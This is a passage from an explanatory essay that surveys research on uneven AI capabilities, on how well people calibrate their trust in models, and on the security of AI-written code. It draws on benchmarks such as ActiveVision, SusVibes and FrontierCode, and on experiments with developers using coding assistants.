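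*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this weakness. Its July 2026 benchmark, ActiveVision, consists of tasks that people solve by looking back and forth, such as following a rope through a tangle, counting the separate fields in an aerial photograph or finding the shapes that match a template. A program first draws each puzzle, so the researchers know the right answer, and an image model then redraws it as a realistic photograph. The outlines and positions are too irregular to describe briefly, so a model can't describe the picture once and reason from the description.

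Six models tried 85 items, five for each of 17 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best with nine right, or 10.6%, but scored zero on 11 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, which led most reasoning and coding leaderboards at the time, solved three items. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved two items, the same number it solved without the picture. It solved nine with maximum reasoning, which raised its cost per item nearly a hundredfold.

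The more objects a picture contained, the larger the share the models left uncounted. On three tasks that required them to follow a path and list what they passed, they usually went wrong in the first step or two, and no model completed a path. When comparing two pictures, they tended to answer that there were no differences.

Zhang and colleagues also ran coding agents that could write their own image-processing programs. The agent using Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the items, compared with 37.6% for the one using GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for the one using Claude Opus 4.8. Shadows and textures often caused errors in the programs. In one maze, a program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path and drew a route through it. The agent looked at the drawing and accepted it, although a person would easily have seen the mistake. Having an agent check its own work is of limited use if the check requires the same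 ability the agent lacks.

The benchmark is small and the six models' scores differ by only a few items, so their order means little. But the gap of 85 percentage points between the best model and people is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

Scores also depend heavily on how the tasks look. BabyVision, an earlier benchmark of visual tasks, included tracing lines through crossings. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3% on these, while most other models scored zero. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one of 25 items on ActiveVision's five path-following tasks, which most people would say test much the same skill.

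### School exams and workplace tasks

Even in ordinary school subjects, the exams that models find hard can differ from those that students find hard. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the official questions from Vietnam's national school-leaving exams. It ranked 18 complete exams by average mark, once for the students and once for each model. If a model's ranking matched the students' exactly, the correlation would be 1. It was 0.04 for Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights anyone can download, and between −0.14 and 0.22 for five models from two companies that keep their weights private.

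The students had their lowest average in the 2025 mathematics exam, 4.78 out of 10, while Qwen scored 10. They did better in that year's history exam, averaging 6.52, but Qwen had its lowest ranking there, scoring higher than 77% of them.

These correlations call for caution. With only 18 exams, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. The strongest models came close to full marks on nearly every exam, so their scores differ little from exam to exam. The students' averages also depend on who sat each exam. In 2025, almost all of the 1.13 million candidates took mathematics, while about 480,000 took history. Still, 18 exams were enough to reveal strong agreement between Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose rankings of the exams had a correlation of 0.86.

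An average can also overstate how well a model does on these exams. In one part, candidates judge four statements as true or false and earn a full point for getting all four right, but only half a point for three. Qwen judged 92.6% of the statements correctly and got 81.0% of the four-statement questions entirely right. If its errors had been independent, that second figure would have been about 74%, so its errors were clustered too. On the 2025 history exam, Qwen ranked at the 77th percentile of students under the official marking, but would have ranked at the 90th if each statement had been marked separately.

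Employers need to predict where a system will fail on work it has not yet done. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to predicting a high jumper's results. If an athlete can reliably clear two metres, we can predict that they will fail at three. If we know only that they cleared 85% of past attempts, we can't predict much without knowing how high the bar was.

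Prunty and colleagues defined 18 basic capabilities, including kinds of memory, control of attention, and understanding of space and of other people. A language model rated how much of each capability a benchmark question demands, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the researchers estimated each AI system's level from the point where its performance broke down. They profiled six systems this way and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which capabilities mattered for their work. The systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families. This suggests that which task an employer gives an AI system may matter more than which supplier the system comes from.

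The final suitability score weights each capability by its importance, so a high score can hide the lack of an essential capability. Suppose a job depends 90% on memory and 10% on spatial understanding. A system with perfect memory and no spatial understanding would score 90%, yet fail every task that needed both. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not test whether a system reaches the level a task demands, and they recommend using it to decide what to try first.

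### General ability and uneven profiles

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together because new models are usually better than old ones at almost everything. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared influence behind the scores a general factor. A model can still have a jagged profile when the general factor is strong, as three invented models show.

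| | Mathematics | Coding | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Newer model | 75% | 65% | 25% |
| Newest model | 90% | 80% | 40% |

Each generation gains 15 points on every test, so a model's rank in mathematics perfectly predicts its rank in counting, and one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet every model is 50 points worse at counting than at mathematics. Correlations measure whether scores move together, not how high they are. If we took ten points off every counting score, the correlations would not change, but each model's profile would become more uneven.

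A general factor lets a buyer infer that the newest model probably counts better than the old one, even if nobody has tested its counting. But a score of 90% in mathematics doesn't show that a model counts well.

Qwen and GPT-5.5 come from different companies but had much the same strong and weak subjects, possibly because the companies train on similar material and reward similar skills. If models often share weak subjects, asking a second model to check the first will catch fewer mistakes than one might hope.

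However, models do not share all their weaknesses. Gemini 4 Carbon led on scientific images but was well behind GPT-6.2 Astra on Humanity's First Exam. On ActiveVision, Fable 5 came fifth of six despite its lead in coding, and the six models mostly solved different items. But the ActiveVision scores are too close to zero to measure any correlation reliably, and Fable 5 did best once the agents could write code.

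### Human ability is uneven too

Prunty and colleagues argue that an employer can't assume an AI system has the basic perception, reasoning and communication skills that adults usually share. With people, employers take these basics for granted and test for skills that differ between adults, such as knowledge of tax law. This answers a possible objection that jaggedness is nothing special, since nobody expects a good surgeon to know tax law and any one person's knowledge has far larger gaps than a leading model's.

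This is a good reason to test the basics, but it does not show that models are more uneven than people in any absolute sense, because part of the difference comes from the scale. Prunty and colleagues based their scale on human ability, so that most adults could meet a demand at level 1 and only a small minority could meet one at level 5. An ordinary adult will look fairly even on such a scale almost by design. If the scale were based on what models find easy, recalling the capitals of 190 countries might be at level 1 and counting coffee mugs at level 5, and people would look jagged. Humanity's First Exam has a similar bias, since it keeps questions that most people get right and some model got wrong.

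For someone deciding whether to trust a model, Karpathy's point that people are used to the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses matters more. The Vietnamese exams suggest that this familiarity helps little with models, though the exams compare whole subjects and don't measure how well people would predict a model's success on individual questions.

### How often a user meets a gap

Gans's distinction between average and experienced error applies to all of these scores. For example, the visual failures that dominated Humanity's First Exam would constantly affect someone who has a model inspect photographs all day, but not someone who never sends it pictures.

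UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, which comes closer to the sampling of real use that Gans recommends. Its makers drew on more than 10 million anonymized interactions with AI agents, and its tasks involve emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded in all three runs in fewer than half of cases. About 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still violated a safety requirement. In a task involving records of a laptop handover, agents failed to spot and hide a confidential access token in 18.6% of attempts, a failure that a user could easily have missed by checking only whether the job was done.

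Scores also depended on the harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another, so a published score may not apply to the same model in a different product.

Results also varied greatly between tasks. The agents tested in ShellBench recommended duplicate or incorrect payments in 40.3% of cases in a task about bills, and overlooked a school pick-up in 79.5% of cases in another. A parent and a bookkeeper using the same agent would see quite different failure rates. To measure their own, they would have to record their requests and find out which results were wrong.

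## Experiments on whether people know when to trust a model

Users who keep no record of a model's mistakes have to judge by impression when to trust it. Their confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers they feel 80% sure of should be correct. Overreliance means accepting a model's output when the model is not reliable enough to justify doing so. Experiments can detect both poor calibration and overreliance because researchers know the right answers and can randomly assign who works with a model.

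### Consultants who trusted GPT-4 too far

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In their experiment, they randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it.

Some of the consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as thinking up a new shoe and planning how to sell it. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher. The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet was misleading without details from the interviews. In this group, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about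 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the training.

The consultants had all the material they needed to catch the mistake. But the researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result shows that skilled people can accept a model's wrong answer, not how often they do. The training didn't protect the consultants and may have made them more trusting. The journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Because GPT-4 is long out of date, the experiment is better evidence about people than about what current models get wrong.

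### What people infer from one answer

Nobody can test a model on every possible question, so people generalize from the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes this with a human generalization function, which gives the probability a person assigns to the model answering one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

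They use an example to show why this matters. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who understands A's limits asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. A user who has seen B solve a multivariable problem trusts it with all of mathematics, asks 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. B can do everything A can, but its user gets more wrong answers. That user also gets 100 more right answers, so whether B is the better tool depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

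Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalize. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, they followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model, could learn. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's expectations in 46% of cases, and a right answer in 32%.

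Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight models. They scored each expectation with the formula

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The number α sets how much a wrong answer matters. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). If α is 1, that threshold is 50%. If α is 99, perhaps because the question is a medical one, it is 99%.

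At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, with 0.569. At 99% it came last, with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B came first, with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when the stakes are high. The reversal is slight, though, and GPT-4 still led at 90%. It is more worrying that all the models scored so low at 99%. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means people would have given the models roughly a 60% chance of getting those questions right.

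Some of the failures involved nearly identical questions. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football team. People who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer a similar question about the same team, but it got that question wrong.

These expectations are BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer, and the survey named no particular model. A programmer who has used the same coding agent for months has seen far more of its answers, but that helps only if the programmer finds out which of them were wrong.

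People might also decide whether to trust a model's answer by how hard the question seems to them. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested this. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but no level of difficulty was low enough that either the models made no mistakes or people reliably noticed them. Earlier models often avoided answering, while later ones more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible. People who checked the answers frequently overlooked the errors.

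The weak link between students' and models' results in the Vietnamese school exams doesn't contradict this, because those results were compared across whole subjects. Within one kind of task, such as addition, a longer sum is likely to be harder for both people and models. How hard a task feels is therefore a useful hint about whether a model will get it right, though models can still fail at tasks that feel easy.

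### Programmers whose code worked but was not secure

Programmers can run their code as well as read it, which should improve their judgement. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, hired 44 professional developers for two tasks. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor, and the other without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other, harder task was to get a user's permission through Google and count the unread messages in their Gmail inbox. The researchers told all the developers that their programs would be assessed for security as well as for whether they worked.

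Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, made it much easier for developers to write working programs. Everyone completed the connection task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it. But Copilot made no significant difference to security, and none of the programs was fully secure. None of the connection programs checked that the name on the server's certificate matched the server they were trying to reach, so an attacker with a certificate for a different server could have intercepted the data.

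Few of the developers realized their code was insecure. After each task, the researchers asked them whether they thought their solution was secure. They answered no for 8 of 44 attempts without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, a difference too small to show that Copilot made them more confident. Because every program was insecure, the experiment also can't show whether developers would have been more confident in secure code.

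Only two developers deliberately mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. One asked for a security review of a working program, received several recommendations and finished the task without acting on them.

Someone who judged the programs by running them would have seen only that the success rate on the Gmail task doubled. Training that rewards working code more than secure code would be expected to produce this pattern, although two tasks and one older model are a narrow test of that idea. Copilot let more people finish a working program without noticing that the program was insecure, but it did not create the problem, since the developers without it were no better at security.

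*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 159 developers, mostly freelancers, who used either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The developers built a small web application in which people could register, log in and manage a list of links, and the researchers scored its security from 0 to 5. Security scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, but more experienced programmers wrote significantly more secure code. Developers did not trust the paid version more than the free one.

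The study had an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups, so it could easily have missed a small one. The researchers also excluded 30 of the original 189 participants because they did not keep to their assigned tools, which may have made the groups less comparable.

In an older and better-known experiment, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks in three programming languages. According to Mousavi and colleagues, participants with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were more likely to overestimate its security. Jost and colleagues add that participants with security experience were less likely to trust the assistant's output and copy it.

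Other early experiments found less harm. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, and those with an AI assistant produced at most 10% more critical security bugs than those without one. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot made code more secure on a complex task and had no effect on a simpler one. The experiments used different models, languages and tasks, any of which could explain why their results differ, so they don't settle whether an assistant makes code less secure in general.

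Oh and colleagues tested overreliance more directly. They gave some of their 30 professional developers an assistant they had tampered with to make it suggest insecure code. Jost and colleagues report that developers using this assistant were more likely to write insecure code, so they didn't reject all of its insecure suggestions.

### Developers' sense of their own speed

Developers should find it easier to judge how long their work takes than how secure it is, because they experience the time directly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this in the first half of 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI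 for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even less accurate. Those in economics predicted a 39% saving, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

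The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would affect the time tasks took. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

The developers were not vibe coding, since they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects extremely well, so an assistant had less to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings and say that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects, where people often vibe code.

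Developers also sometimes underrate the help they get from AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial in which developers wrote a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated the gain at only about 35%. Because developers err in both directions, a manager can't correct their estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

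METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have made no difference. The confidence interval runs from a 38% reduction in time to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

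METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks developers probably gain more from AI than the figures show. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30–50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

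If developers held back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial understates the benefit. However, they chose those tasks using the same kind of forecast that was very wrong in the first trial. Developers may still be right about which tasks benefit most, even if they are too optimistic about the average. METR's conclusion is therefore plausible, but nobody can tell from this trial how much of the benefit it missed.

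METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and their median estimate was that they worked three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. Two of them had public work that METR could look at, and METR was confident that both had overstated the change.

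The tools have improved greatly since the first trial, so the 19% slowdown is probably out of date. But developers also misjudged their own speed, and that finding does not depend on how good the tools were. We should be cautious about self-reported gains until someone measures them.

### Practice, experience and warnings

In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues found no clear learning effect over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. At the end, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time, although it had not. This fits Gans's argument that learning where a tool works can be slow. A programmer who uses AI for a task does not see how long it would have taken without AI.

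The evidence on experience is mixed. Jost and colleagues found that experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but this may be because they write better code themselves rather than because they are better at spotting a model's mistakes. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, less experienced developers tended to judge the security of their programs less accurately, though the trend was not statistically significant. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) compared professionals who had learned their trade before AI tools existed, those who had adopted the tools mid-career and those who had always had them. A developer's group did not reliably predict how well they handled security in the coding sessions. Because this study was qualitative, it is weaker evidence than Jost and colleagues' experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that senior programmers will catch mistakes that junior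 ones miss.

A tool could also help by showing how uncertain a model is. Some commercial tools highlight the text to which the model gave the lowest probability. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study in which this highlighting did not change programmers' behaviour. One possible reason is that improbable text need not be wrong. A model may split its probability between two equally good variable names, then give a high probability to a common but insecure line. Highlighting can direct programmers' attention to errors when it marks the places where errors are likely, rather than the text the model rated as improbable.

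*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Making people work on a problem before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance but took more effort. People who vibe code because they can't program would gain little from this, since they have no answer of their own to compare with the model's.

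People may also decide how carefully to check by weighing the effort against the benefit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people engaged more with a task when checking took less effort or more was at stake. It also cites a review by Fok and Weld, who concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

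If this is right, a general warning that AI-written code may contain errors will do little, because it doesn't make checking any easier. The owner of the online shop would still have to read thousands of lines of code or pay someone to do it. A tool that logged in as one customer and showed the owner another customer's order would make that flaw obvious in seconds, even to an owner who had never read code.

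## Laboratory tests of AI-written code

Programmers who work with an assistant can correct its code, so experiments on them measure the person and the model together. Researchers can also test a coding agent on its own. They give it a task, let it write the code, then run functional and security tests on the result. Nobody reads the code before the tests, so the procedure resembles vibe coding with a single request.

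The tests measure the share of solutions that work and the share that both work and are secure. Researchers usually count a solution as secure only if it works, because otherwise an empty program would count as secure. The two scores can be used to calculate the share of working programs that are vulnerable, which is what someone needs to know if they put a program online after trying it and finding that it works.

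Early tests were simpler. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) had GitHub Copilot complete short pieces of code and found that about 40% of the results were vulnerable. They did not test whether the code worked, and the model is long obsolete, so the figure is now only of historical interest. Another often-repeated figure, that about 45% of AI-written code samples contain a security flaw, comes from Veracode, which sells tools for finding such flaws. Such rates depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose, so they do not describe AI-written code in general.

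### Feature requests rebuilt from old mistakes

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a benchmark built from vulnerabilities that programmers had already found and fixed in open-source software. The benchmark has 186 tasks from 100 Python projects, narrowed down from more than 20,000 records of such fixes.

Each task started from the version of the project just before the security fix, when the feature worked but was vulnerable. One coding agent deleted the feature, and another wrote a request for it, under instructions not to mention security. The agent being tested then received the project and the request, and had to write the feature again.

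The projects' own programmers wrote most of the tests, adding security tests when they fixed the flaw. Zhao and colleagues ran the functional and security tests on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both.

A security test can still be unfair if it rejects any solution that differs from the original programmers' code. Five software engineers checked the security tests and found that 6.5% had this flaw and another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. The engineers revised the tests before Zhao and colleagues settled on the final 186 tasks.

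The average task involves a project with 236,000 lines of code and a missing feature that the original programmers wrote in 175 lines. The tasks cover 79 types of weakness from a public catalogue. On average, a task comes with 67 functional tests but only three or four security tests.

### A password check that reveals usernames

One task comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The agent has to write the function that checks a visitor's password. A well-designed site stores only a scrambled version of the password, scrambles whatever the visitor types in the same way, and compares the two. The scrambling is deliberately slow, so that trying millions of guesses takes an attacker a long time.

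Some accounts have no usable password, for example because their owners sign in through another service. For these accounts, the function should always reject the visitor. Claude 4 Sonnet, working in a harness called SWE-agent, wrote code that correctly rejected the visitor immediately, and it passed the functional tests. But when a visitor enters a username that does not exist, Django still runs the slow scrambling. An unusually quick rejection therefore lets an attacker infer that the account exists, which helps with targeted spam and phishing. The original programmers' fix runs a fake calculation before rejecting the visitor, so that both cases take about the same time.

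Someone testing the login page would be very unlikely to notice the difference. Another flaw would take even longer to find by using the program. Websites keep visitors logged in with a cookie, a piece of data stored in the browser, and usually stop accepting it after a while. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that recorded how long a login should last but never checked whether that time had passed, so a thief could still use a cookie copied months earlier.

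### How much of the working code was vulnerable

Zhao and colleagues tested four models in each of three harnesses, which makes 12 settings. In every setting, they reminded the agent to follow good security practice. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working solutions. It solved 57.0% of the tasks by the functional tests alone, but only 11.8% by both sets of tests. The share of its working solutions that were vulnerable was therefore

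(57.0 − 11.8) / 57.0 = 79.3%.

The highest secure score was 12.9%, for SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro. Larger changes were harder. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a working and secure solution for 15.4% of the tasks where the original programmers had edited a single file, and for 3.0% of those where they had edited more than two.

Zhao and colleagues then gave this agent more help with security. In one variation, they had it first pick the most relevant weaknesses from a list. Its secure score rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its functional score fell by seven points to 50.0%. The researchers suggest that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements. It picked about seven types of weakness per task, when usually only one was relevant, and still missed the relevant one at least a third of the time.

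In the other variation, they told the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid. This lowered the functionality score by only 1.6 points and raised the secure score to 15.1%, but nearly three quarters of the working solutions were still vulnerable. The security gains were only five or six tasks out of 186, so they could be due to chance.

### What newer models score

Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025, and later models do much better. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, runs a public leaderboard based on SusVibes but scores it differently (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). It leaves out tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess, and it gives no credit when an agent copies the project's real fix or remembers it from training.

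The table shows scores for Anthropic's models, all run in the same harness, Claude Code. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports the earlier scores, and Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports the latest.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Vulnerable share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 87% |
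| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as Fable 5.1 in September, with 82.1% of its solutions working and 34.1% also secure. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) compares accepting code because it passes its functional tests to flipping a coin. Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 67 were secure, and a reviewer would have to check all 156 to find them. Haynes estimates that this review would cost about $7,800 at half an hour per solution, more than ten times the cost of generating the code.

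Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the projects' real fixes, so its lower functional score does not mean that it is worse at programming. A user working on one of these projects might be happy with a remembered fix, but a new application has no published fixes to remember. The score that excludes recalled fixes is therefore the better guide for most vibe coders. The removals also make it hard to say whether the drop in the vulnerable share, from 57% to 43%, is a real improvement.

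Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* puts the uncertainty at two to three points, based on ten repeated runs on a sample of 20 tasks. The harness can change a score by more than that. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got a secure score of 19.6% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor.

Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that coding agents need security tools, but it did not create the tasks, and its results for older models are close to the academic ones. When it retested SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet for its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, 55.3% of solutions worked and 7.8% were secure, a lower security rate than Zhao and colleagues had found.

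### Tasks that people had first got wrong

The main objection to SusVibes is that it contains only features that a human programmer once wrote insecurely. As with Humanity's First Exam, the failure rate on tasks selected for past failures is weak evidence of the rate on ordinary tasks.

SusVibes also can't show whether agents write less secure code than people. It includes a feature only if the original programmers' version failed the security tests, so those programmers would score zero, and comparing them with Fable 5.1, which scored 37.4%, would be unfair. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give the same requests to programmers who had never seen the projects.

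The scores could also be too generous, because the security tests look only for the flaw that somebody eventually found in the original code.

DryRun Security, another company that sells security tools, tested coding agents on ordinary tasks instead. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) describes the test. Three agents, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each built a web app for tracking children's allergies and an online racing game. DryRun wrote normal product descriptions that did not mention security and had the agents submit each feature as a pull request. Its scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 pull requests.

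In every version of the game, the server accepted scores and balances from the player's computer without checking them, so a player could make them up. All the agents wrote code to limit how often someone could send requests, which makes passwords harder to guess, but none connected it to the application.

This answers part of the objection, since DryRun did not choose tasks on which people had failed. But the 87% rate depends on what DryRun's own scanner counts as a vulnerability, and the company did not have human programmers build the same apps for comparison. Two apps are also a very small sample. The allergy app had nine issues before the agents began, and OpenAI's agent left it with eight.

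Academic researchers also wrote tasks from scratch for *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025). It tests models on building back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle data such as accounts and orders. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in several programming frameworks, and its security tests run expert-designed attacks on the finished programs. According to the project's website, the best model on an early leaderboard failed to write a correct and secure program in 62% of cases, and on average about half of the correct programs were insecure. Those models are now old, but the result shows that models can write working but insecure code even when the task isn't based on a feature that human programmers had got wrong.

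*SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, extends this kind of testing to C and C++, where a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite a program's memory. Its 105 tasks, drawn from 41 open-source projects, recreate the situations in which programmers introduced vulnerabilities. SusVibes starts from the code at the time of the fix, which may be years later, when the surrounding code has changed. Recreating the original situation allows a closer comparison with the programmer, but the comparison is still lopsided because the benchmark includes only tasks where programmers had introduced vulnerabilities.

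### Packages that do not exist

Some risks lie outside the code that the model writes. Programmers usually rely on packages, which are ready-made software that other people have published in public registries. An installer downloads a package by name. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and Jha and colleagues include this risk in their survey of threats to vibe coding.

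Usually the mistake is harmless, because the installer reports an error and the agent tries something else. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who finds out which names models tend to invent can publish malicious packages under them. The installer then reports no error. If the package also does roughly what the generated code needs, the finished program works, and the vibe coder has no reason to suspect anything.

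Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models and found that about 5% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with about 22% for models with downloadable weights. These models are also out of date, and a current agent can check that a package exists before installing it. This check protects the user only until an attacker registers the name. The agent then also has to judge whether the package is trustworthy.

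Functional tests don't protect against a malicious package, because a program that uses it may still pass all of them. The package can also do damage during installation, before any test runs. Many agents at L3 and above install packages without asking, which removes the last chance for a person to check the package's name.

### Changes that a maintainer would reject

Code can also be secure and do what was asked, yet be so badly written that a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would reject it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They also listed what they would look for in a solution, such as good tests, a consistent style and no changes beyond what the task required. Some of these criteria are blocking, meaning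 that a maintainer would reject any change that failed one.

In October, Cognition, the company behind the benchmark and the coding agent Devin, released a harder version. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has stricter criteria and larger tasks, including security fixes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3%. The three had been much closer on the previous version, scoring between 47.5% and 54.6%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

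Fable 5.2's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would accept. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and one that passes them all is scored on how well it meets the full set of criteria. If six solutions out of ten pass the blocking criteria and score 80% each, the average is 48%, even though 60% of the solutions contain nothing that a maintainer would refuse outright. Since no solution can score above 100%, the share that passes the blocking criteria must be at least as high as the average score, which for Fable 5.2 means at least 49.1%.

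The score also combines different kinds of failure. A solution that doesn't work gets zero, so the benchmark does not show how much working code a maintainer would reject.

A vibe coder may not care about style, since nobody will read the code, but other criteria matter more. Cognition writes that models have trouble working out what the user wants, respecting unstated constraints, and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. For example, an agent might add a second discount calculation to an online shop instead of reusing the first. The shop works, but if somebody asks for a new tax rule months later and the agent changes only one of the two calculations, some customers will pay the wrong price.

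### Did security lag behind?

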